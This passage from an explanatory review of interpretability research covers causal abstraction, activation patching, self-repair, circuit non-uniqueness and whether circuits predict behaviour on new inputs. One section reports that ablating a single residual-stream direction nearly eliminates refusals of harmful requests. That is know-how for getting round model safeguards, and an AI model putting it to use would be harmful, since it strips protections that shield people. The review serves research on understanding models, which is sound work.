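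If the network also outputs 12, the result supports the guess. With these inputs, other guesses about L lead to different outputs.

| What L carries | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| None of the numbers | 9 |
| x | 10 |
| y | 11 |
| x and y, or their sum | 12 |
| z | 13 |
| x and z, or their sum | 14 |
| y and z, or their sum | 15 |
| All three, or the total | 16 |

Ablating L would show only that L affects the output. The swap gives much more information about what L carries, but it cannot distinguish a location that stores x + y from one that stores x and y separately.

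Causal abstraction is the general relation behind this test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define it using two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network N into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm A. The algorithm abstracts the network if

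τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(A_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a stated set. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Researchers usually test a sample of base and source inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the two outputs agree. The idea is not specific to networks. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers have also used it to study weather patterns and human brains.

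A variable in the algorithm need not match a single neuron. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network that checks whether two inputs are equal. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The inputs are equal when the two neurons have the same activation, so neither neuron carries the answer alone. Trained networks usually spread information over many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search therefore looks for a rotation of the activation space that puts each variable along its own axes.

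A successful abstraction supports counterfactuals of the form "if L had carried the sum from that input, the output would have been this". But interchange interventions only insert values that L takes on some real input, so they do not show what would happen if L held a value that no tested input produces.

### Used but not needed

In many reports of circuits, researchers infer from "the model used this head" that "without this head, the model would not have answered that way". Philosophers have known for decades that this inference can fail. In a standard example, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies to neural networks, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's throw causes the bottle to break because her rock gets there first, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption. If the rocks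 hit at the same time, and either would have been enough, it is overdetermination.

Overdetermination can arise in a simple way in networks. Suppose two neurons each add 8 to the input of a third, whose activation is 1/(1 + e^−(s − 4)), where s is the total input. With both neurons active, the activation is very close to 1. With one ablated, it is still 0.98, but with both ablated, it drops to 0.02. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time might conclude that neither mattered.

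The phrase "without this head" is also ambiguous, because different kinds of ablation and patching can give different results. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a pair of values that the neurons never take together. Replacing the activations with this average shows what the network does in a state that no input would produce.

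### What happens when researchers remove a part

The indirect-object circuit contains the best-known case of preemption in a language model. When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, the backup heads compensated so well that the difference between the two names' logits fell by only about 5%. The backups are an example of the gap in Craver's test, since ablating them while the regular heads are working has little effect.

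McGrath and colleagues (2023) found something similar in whole layers, in *The Hydra Effect*. After they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so could teach it to cope with damage.

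In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. Later components often made up for part of the loss. This self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes overshot, so that the model favoured the token more strongly than before. Some of the self-repair comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the network computes the logits. If removing a head's contribution shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda found that this could restore up to 30% of the head's direct contribution.

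Self-repair means that researchers need to specify what they hold fixed. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", ablating it might lower the logit by only 0.5, because later layers add 1.5 more than before. If those layers' outputs had stayed the same, the logit would have fallen by 2. Both counterfactuals are true. The figure of 2 describes what the head contributed to the actual run, which is closer to what Bogen cared about. Someone who plans to delete the head from a working model needs the figure of 0.5.

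Neuroscientists have had the same problem with brains. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupted their song, while birds with permanent damage to that region recovered. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one hemisphere recovered quickly after researchers briefly silenced it, but not when they silenced both hemispheres. That contrast showed that each hemisphere could restore the other, which no experiment on one side alone could have established.

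### Causes that a circuit leaves out

The natural remedy is to ablate combinations of parts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10^43 sets in total. Mueller concludes that researchers who do not test every combination cannot be sure of finding the full mechanism. Preemption is easier to handle than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate the parts they have already found and look for others that start to matter. When an effect is overdetermined, they may have no indication of where to look.

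Mueller suggests both removing a component's activity when it is present and adding it when it is absent. In the two-neuron example, activating either neuron when both are silent would reveal its effect. He also says that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so each makes some measurable difference. The clearest evidence of missed causes therefore concerns backup components.

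Circuits can also omit causes because counterfactual dependence does not always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a neuron can strongly affect a second neuron, which strongly affects the output, while the first has almost no overall effect on the output. A method that keeps only components with a large effect on the output will drop the first neuron, even though it helps explain what the second does.

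Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists, in which a feature that promotes the next number appeared in the fourth layer with nothing leading into it. Mueller applied the same method again, but measured effects on that feature instead of on the final output. In the new circuit, features that detect particular numbers feed features for lists of numbers, which feed features for increasing sequences. The earlier circuit might have been enough to predict the effect of deleting the next-number feature, but it did not show which inputs would activate the feature.

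### Many circuits in one network

Even if researchers could test every combination, they might find several circuits that work equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first tested each candidate circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what was left. In this network, 85 circuits reproduced XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

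The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms for this network, but both fitted, and the team found 159 ways of mapping them onto its neurons with perfect accuracy. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though not to one.

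These are toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise the researchers added. A richer task might rule out more of the alternatives. But the researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that explanations are not unique, since an explanation that predicts a network's behaviour and helps people control it may be good enough. For claims about what would have happened, non-uniqueness matters only if the surviving explanations imply different results. All 85 circuits give the same XOR outputs on the tested inputs, but they differ in which neurons compute those outputs, so they suggest different answers about what would happen if one of the neurons failed.

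Even if a circuit reproduces the network's answers after everything outside it is deleted, deleting just one neuron outside it could change those answers. The neurons outside the circuit may cancel one another out, as the Negative Name Movers offset the Name Movers in GPT-2, and deleting one could upset that balance. The only way to find out what a particular deletion does is to test it.

### When every algorithm fits

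Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activation space before looking for an algorithm's variables in it. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the translation between activations and variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any reversible translation, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that performs it.

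The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that no layer loses information. At every layer, each possible output must be reachable from some activation. The network must be large enough, and suitably arranged, to fit the algorithm's variables. The network must also solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real models, though they acknowledge that some outputs might be unreachable.

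Such a result holds because a sufficiently complicated translation can run the algorithm itself, so the network only has to carry enough information. Since no layer loses information, the translation can work out from the activations which input the network received, and look up what the algorithm's variables would be. Since every output is reachable from every layer, it can also turn any change to those variables into an activation that produces the right answer.

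Sutter and colleagues found that they could learn such translations in practice. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences about two people, similar to those in the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear translation, it matched untrained models with random weights, reaching 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out sentences. These models cannot do the task. Without a swap, the translation and its inverse cancel out, so the model's answers are as bad as before. The model gives the right answers only when the translation rewrites its activations.

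In the largest Pythia model, by contrast, rotations and similar linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. This suggests that a linear match is evidence about the network. But there is no proof that networks store everything linearly, and researchers have found non-linear codes in some small networks. Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in which researchers who allow only linear maps may miss real mechanisms, while those who allow any map will find whatever algorithm they look for.

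Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier form of this problem. They argued that if running a program only requires some mapping from physical states to the program's states, almost any object runs almost any program. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping also has to preserve causal relations and counterfactuals. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Sutter's theorem is a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its mappings preserve both.

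They nevertheless accept the broad definition. On their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation makes the two match, because the translation would let someone control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do on new inputs or after more training, rather than to understand a fixed list of its behaviours at one moment. A contrived translation doesn't help them predict what the network will do in those new conditions.

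One of their examples shows how a translation can be contrived. In it, a circuit takes two pairs of inputs and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One internal variable, D₁, records whether the two inputs in the first pair match. Another, D₂, is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs. The circuit never checks the second pair separately, but an observer can define a new variable, "D₁ and D₂ agree", whose value always shows whether the second pair matches. In the new description, the circuit seems to check each pair and then compare the results. To intervene on the first comparison in this description, however, the observer has to replace the rule that computes D₂ with one that depends only on the second pair.

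This reply works, and the counterfactuals that an unrestricted translation supports are all true, but they only describe what would happen if someone rewrote the network's activations in an elaborate way. They do not imply anything about what would happen if someone ablated a head or typed a different prompt, which is what people usually want to know. If a network uses a variable in its own processing, a new input that should change the variable is likely to change it. There is no reason to expect this of a contrived variable. Experiments are needed to determine whether circuits found with simpler maps predict behaviour on new inputs.

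### Climbing Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. The first is about association, or whether two things go together. The second is about intervention, or what happens, usually on average, if someone changes one of them. The third is about counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not generally answer questions at a higher one. For example, a drug trial can show that a treatment helps patients on average without showing whether a particular patient who recovered would have recovered without it.

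Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability researchers often overlook these differences. A simple classifier that can tell from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request shows an association. Changing the activations and finding that refusals become more common shows the effect of an intervention on the tested prompts. Neither result shows that the researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that it will work the same way on a new kind of jailbreak. The team examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

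Much of this is persuasive, and the experiments on backup heads support it. But Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and that ordinary patching does not establish them. In one example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have output if its fifth layer had held the activations from "The Colosseum is in". Following Pearl, they divide the reasoning into three steps: inferring the hidden background factors that explain the original run, making the change, and working out the result with those factors held fixed. They say that patching performs only the second step, because it lacks a model of how the hidden factors behave.

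This is a serious obstacle with a patient, because nobody can list all the background factors or treat the same person twice from the same starting point. A network's background consists of the weights, the prompt and any random numbers, all of which the experimenter has. Rerunning the same prompt with the fifth layer changed therefore completes all three steps. The network's own program is the model that Joshi and colleagues ask for. Mueller, a co-author of the position paper, had written in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers fully control the computation.

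Computers round numbers, and the order of operations can affect the rounding, so a rerun may occasionally differ from the original. When tokens are sampled, a counterfactual has a definite answer, but the answer can depend on the order in which the software lists the tokens, which has nothing to do with the model. Suppose the software gives "Mary", "John" and "them" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It lays these end to end from 0 to 1 in that order, draws a random number, and picks the token whose range contains it. If the number is 0.75, it picks "John". After an intervention, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the same number picks "them". If the software had listed "them" first, 0.75 would have picked "John" both times.

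Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case when a counterfactual is about concepts instead of activations. "If the model had not recognised the request as harmful, it would have answered" does not specify which activations to change. Several changes might count as removing the recognition, and some might also remove other information, such as the topic of the request. Rerunning the network shows the result of each change, but not which change matches the sentence. Each rerun also tests only one prompt, so claims about all prompts of some kind need further evidence.

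### What it costs to establish a claim

If rerunning answers one question at a time, how many reruns does a general claim need? He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, derived a lower limit. They consider claims such as "some set of two heads carries the answer on more than 90% of prompts". Many possible mechanisms would make this false, and the hardest to rule out is the one whose experimental results would look most like those of the real network. The team measures how far apart the two are by

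D*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a).

Here θ is the network's actual mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each a is an experiment the researcher can run, w_a is the share of trials devoted to it, and P_θ^a gives the probabilities of its results. The KL divergence is the average evidence per trial favouring θ over θ′. D* is the average evidence per trial against the most similar false alternative, with the best mix of experiments.

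Suppose a researcher wants a procedure that asserts a false claim with probability at most α, and that is sure to assert a true one eventually. He and colleagues proved that it needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials on average. For α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens when the experiments cannot distinguish the real mechanism from a false alternative. The team constructed two small networks with identical inputs and outputs but different internal connections. Tests that only read the output could never tell them apart, while recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

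For a claim about heads, each trial is an interchange intervention. Researchers take two prompts with different answers and copy the outputs of the chosen heads from one run into the other. The trial succeeds if the model then favours the answer to the prompt that supplied the copied outputs. With a threshold of 90%, the formula gives a minimum of about 42 trials on average if the true success rate is 99%, about 180 if it is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

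Researchers who only measure the success rate on a batch of prompts can easily go wrong when the true rate is near the threshold. With 100 prompts and a true rate near 90%, the standard error is about three percentage points. The risk grows when they test many sets of heads and report the best. He and colleagues examined claims about GPT-2 small and five similar models that were false by half a percentage point. Using estimates from 100 prompts, they accepted these claims 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts, 16% of the time. Their own procedure produces a certificate, which is a checked guarantee, here with an error rate of at most 5%. It certified none of the false claims in 3,600 attempts.

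They then tried the procedure on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they registered the claim and predicted how many interventions it would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims.

Similar behaviour often came from different circuits. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer in the indirect-object task at the 90% threshold, while two were enough in each of the five similar models. These circuits are smaller than Wang's 26-head circuit because the researchers only looked for heads that carry the finished answer at the last word. They also followed one training run of another model, Pythia-160m. Its accuracy on the task stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, but the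 share of prompts on which its best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A correct claim about that head at one point in training would have been wrong later, although the model's answers had hardly changed.

The team also certified some negative claims, such as that no pair of heads in a model carries the answer on 90% of prompts. These took far more interventions, between 100,000 and 300,000, because the procedure has to rule out every pair. The negative result covers all pairs of heads, but not all prompts. Each trial used a prompt pair drawn at random from a fixed collection or from templates, and the certificates are about success rates over that distribution. A set of heads can pass at the 90% threshold and still fail on nearly one prompt in ten. The certificate does not identify those prompts or cover other kinds of prompts.

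The same limits apply to a result about safety. In five of the models, He and colleagues certified, with at most 200 interventions per model, that removing a single direction from the residual stream makes the model refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Before the removal, the models refused between 65% and 91% of 572 harmful requests. Afterwards, they refused at most 1.4%. This is strong evidence that refusals of requests like these depend on that direction. It does not show that the models cannot refuse without it, since they still refused a few requests and might refuse more of a different kind.

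## Can a circuit found on familiar inputs predict behaviour on new ones?

People send models many kinds of prompts that He's certificates do not cover, and a circuit would be much more useful if it also predicted the model's behaviour on those. An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input absent from the model's training data, or from the data researchers used to build an explanation. For example, a Spanish prompt may be out-of-distribution for an explanation built on English prompts even if the model saw plenty of Spanish in training.

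Researchers test an explanation on new inputs by building it from familiar inputs only, working out what it implies for the new ones, and then running the network on them.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Small networks allow the cleanest tests, because researchers can decide exactly what the training data leave open. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to forty round brackets as true or false. Two different rules fit the training data perfectly. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j brackets of a string of length n. Under the counting rule, a string is true if

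o(n) = c(n).

Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up properly, which adds the condition

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could learn either rule and get every answer right. The team then tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that were not properly nested. All of these are true under the counting rule and false under the nesting rule.

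Some models followed a third rule on the new strings, labelling a string true if it begins with an opening bracket. The string `())(()` illustrates the three rules.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

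The string is true by the counting rule because it has three brackets of each kind, and it is also true by the first-symbol rule. It is false by the nesting rule because the difference drops below zero at the third position. The string `))((` is true by the counting rule but false by the other two. Telling the three rules apart takes at least two strings.

The models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in random seed and in weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights towards zero during training. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the familiar kind, but they behaved very differently on the new ones. Sixty-six followed the counting rule on every new string, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another 28 gave the nesting rule's answer on at least 90% of the new strings, but only three of those gave it on all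 1,000.

### Reading the rule from attention

The models output their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li's team looked at where each head attended from that marker. They call a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point, as they do at the third position of `())(()`. A head tracks violations in a string if every violation gets more attention than every other position, or if every violation gets less. The team searched for heads that did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions.

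They expected a model with such a head to follow the nesting rule on a kind of string it had never seen. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting answer on more than half the new strings. But only 68% of the models that mostly followed the nesting rule had such a head, so checking for one would miss the other 32%.

A model's training settings also help to predict its rule. For example, every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule. The team therefore compared the heads with a predictor that used only depth, width and weight decay. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen model that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

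| Models to predict | Tracking heads | Training settings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection of held-out models | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay | 0.73 | 0.54 |

When the predictors had already seen models with the same training settings, examining the heads worked less well than using the settings. When the combination of settings was new, the settings were almost useless, but the heads still gave a fair indication. Someone with one new model and no similar ones to compare it with is closer to the second situation.

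Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. The training data fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Heads that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences again predicted which rule a model would use, with a score of 0.76 on held-out models.

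### A sign of the rule that works against it

The natural explanation is that the tracking heads apply the nesting rule. To test this, Li's team forced every head to attend equally to all positions available to it and left the rest of the network unchanged. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can still apply the nesting rule under this restriction. For example, one layer can count each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, then average these values up to each position. The average is negative exactly where the rule is violated. A second layer can then check whether any of the averages is negative.

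The effect of flattening attention depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. All the new strings end with equal counts, so their last bracket is never a violation. Flattening attention made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less often, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. But it made models with sign-matching heads follow the rule more often, so their attention had been suppressing the rule, even though having such a head made a model more likely to follow it.

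Training can produce both a rule and a head that interferes with it, so the head can be a good sign that the model has learned the rule. Sweating is similarly a good sign that someone is hot, even though it cools them down. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

However, the team got this result when they sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. When the team sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The evidence for suppression therefore concerns heads that are sign-matching on the new strings, and nobody could have identified all of those from familiar strings alone.

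Experiments on familiar strings would also have been a poor guide to what the heads did on new ones. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated with the effect on new strings. In the question-forming models, ablating the heads that predicted the rule had almost no effect on either kind of sentence.

Li and colleagues conclude that prediction and causal explanation are separate goals. They compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair with tolerance to painkillers without editing any genes. Such correlations seem sufficient for predicting which rule a model will follow, but they aren't enough for someone who wants to change the rule, since deleting a sign-matching head to weaken the nesting rule could strengthen it instead.

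### A leftover circuit

Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 followed the first-symbol rule on the new strings. A model with 99% accuracy on familiar strings can't have been relying on that rule there, because the rule would get every true string right but only half the false ones, for an accuracy of 75%.

Li and colleagues think these models contain a circuit left over from early in training, when looking at the first bracket was an easy way to do better than guessing. On their account, the model later learns a better method that overrides this circuit on familiar strings, but the old circuit takes over when the input is unfamiliar.

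Two observations support this account. Weight decay tends to remove weights that no longer help, and all sixty one-layer models trained with it followed the counting rule. Many one-layer models that ended up with the counting rule also appeared to pass through a first-symbol stage. But the team inferred the circuit from the models' behaviour and did not locate it in the weights, so the circuit is still a hypothesis.

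If the hypothesis is correct, researchers could explain every answer a model gives on familiar inputs and still miss the circuit that determines its answers on other inputs. Ablating that circuit on familiar inputs would have no detectable effect, so the usual tests would not reveal it. It would be harder to find than backup heads, which become active on familiar inputs when someone disables the regular heads.

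### Checking whether a language model used its usual mechanism

Nobody can train hundreds of large language models to see which internal patterns go with which rule. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, instead asked whether a known mechanism could show which of a single model's answers were right. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, on five tasks:

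- giving the name that occurs only once in a passage
- deciding whether a price falls within a range
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter.

For each task, the researchers took an algorithm proposed in earlier work and used distributed alignment search to find where the model stores the algorithm's key variable.

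Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether that variable has the correct value. Suppose the new prompt is about Anna and Tom, and Tom is about to give someone a book. The variable should record that the name occurring once came first. The researchers copy the activations that store this variable into a run on another prompt, in which Ruth and Paul are working and Ruth is about to give something away. The model normally answers "Paul", the second name. If the copied activations carry the value "first", it should now answer "Ruth". The researchers repeat this with several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. The more often the swap has the predicted effect, the more likely they judge the model's answer to the new prompt to be correct.

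Value probing uses less compute and needs no swaps. The team trains a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the same location, and treats an uncertain reading as a sign that the model's answer is wrong.

The paper compares these methods with two common alternatives. One is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own output. The other is a probe, a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using activations at the prompt's last token, whatever role those activations play. The scores are again AUROC, here the chance that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

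On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation scored between 0.79 and 0.999. It was not clearly better than the probe, which scored slightly higher on prices, exam questions and Harry Potter. The team then changed details in the prompts that should not matter to the task, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. Some of the results are below.

| Change to the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence (best version) | Probe at last token |
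|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated names: Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Cities: Japanese template | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Cities: examples all from one country | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Exam questions: distracting extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased request | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

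Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten new settings. The probe's score fell from 0.82 on familiar prompts about repeated names to 0.44 on rephrased versions, which is worse than guessing. Value probing was inconsistent, scoring 0.805 on the rephrased prompts but only 0.611 on those with Chinese names.

This is good evidence that mechanisms found on familiar prompts can be informative about unfamiliar ones. However, the method needs activations from the model's run on the new prompt, so it can show that a particular answer is probably wrong but can't predict which changes to a prompt will disrupt the mechanism. Li's method does make predictions in advance, but only about a model's general rule.

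Huang and colleagues also found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer when swapped, but were poor predictors of whether it was right. This is probably because the model computes these early values easily whether or not it later makes a mistake. A feature can therefore influence an answer or predict whether it is right without doing both.

A simpler approach is to measure whether a new prompt activates the usual circuit. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. For each model, they identified the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to sums in digits. When a model made little use of these units on a sum in words, its answer was almost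 always wrong, while answers that drew heavily on them were more likely to be right but still uncertain.

Most answers in words were wrong anyway, so the near-certain failures are less impressive than they seem. In one model, the team also compared the circuit with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty. The two explained about equal shares of the variation in English, but entropy explained nearly four times as much in Spanish. The circuit still added information that entropy lacked.

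Harder reasoning is more difficult to predict. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition in which entrants use the internals of a model that has solved an olympiad problem to predict whether it will also solve altered versions. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. In a preliminary trial on one model with eight billion parameters, a probe of its activations reached 58%, and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning reached 69%.

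### Failures that a mechanism suggests

A mechanism can also point to a specific weakness. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens and cannot see the page, so it tracks the number of characters since the last line break and compares this with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room remains. It then combines that estimate with the length of the word it expects next. In one prompt with lines about 50 characters wide, the current line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

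Some of the heads involved in counting attend from one line break to the previous one. The researchers found that in listings of changes to computer code, where "@@" marks the start of a changed section, these heads sometimes attended to "@@" instead. This suggested that "@@" might also disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted it into the prompt about aluminium without changing the length of the line, the heads did attend to it, and this interfered with the prediction of a line break. The researchers compare this to visual illusions in which arrowheads change how long a line looks.

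Nonsense characters might disrupt any prediction, so the team also tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely continuation. The few that had a large effect were mostly pairs used in code or as separators. The more a pair drew away the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to lower the probability of a line break. This makes it much more likely that "@@" worked for the reason the team proposed.

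The clue came from observing the heads on a wide range of text. Had researchers studied only neatly wrapped prose, they would have concluded that the heads attend to line breaks, which is true of such prose but doesn't help predict how the heads treat "@@". Such descriptions can also fail for ordinary inputs outside the range studied. Gurnee's team based their account on lines of 15 to 150 characters, and found that the model represents the character count along a twisting curve that partly resembles a helix. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that in another model an idealised helix explained 69% of the variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300.

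Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, deduced failures more directly. They trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron therefore has few connections, so the circuits are small enough to read. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list.

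The circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention head then averages this signal over all the preceding text, so k opening brackets among n tokens give roughly k/n. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

A model that detects nested lists from the average number of opening brackets per token, rather than from a count, should make mistakes on some new inputs. Suppose it treats a list as nested when the average is above 0.15. A simple list of ten tokens with one opening bracket gives 0.1, and a nested list of the same length with two gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to forty tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to treat it as a simple list. A comment containing two stray opening brackets before the simple list would raise its average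 to 3/12, or 0.25, and we would expect the model to write one bracket too many.

Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and the model failed as predicted each time. They tested the long lists on the complete model as well as on the isolated circuit, so components outside the circuit could have corrected the error, as backup heads do in GPT-2. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Those models may compute a similar average, but the errors alone do not prove it. The approach is currently impractical for large models, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

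### From tested inputs to untested ones

A successful prediction supports a counterfactual about inputs, such as "if that list had been longer, the model would have closed it wrongly". Gao's long lists also prove that the model can close a nested list wrongly. But Li's successes fall well short of showing that a model never breaks its rule. About 131 billion strings of exactly forty brackets have equal counts but do not nest, and the team tested 1,000 strings in total. A perfect score on a random sample of that size would be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, and most of the models that the tracking heads correctly identified did not have a perfect score.

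To generalise further, researchers need a reason to think the model processes the untested inputs with the same circuit. Several groups examined this in 2026, with mixed results.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of four standard tasks, for example by using three people instead of two in the indirect-object task. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of versions. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to say what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.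 When a circuit fails to transfer, it no longer explains the model's behaviour on the new prompts, but the complete model may still answer them correctly.

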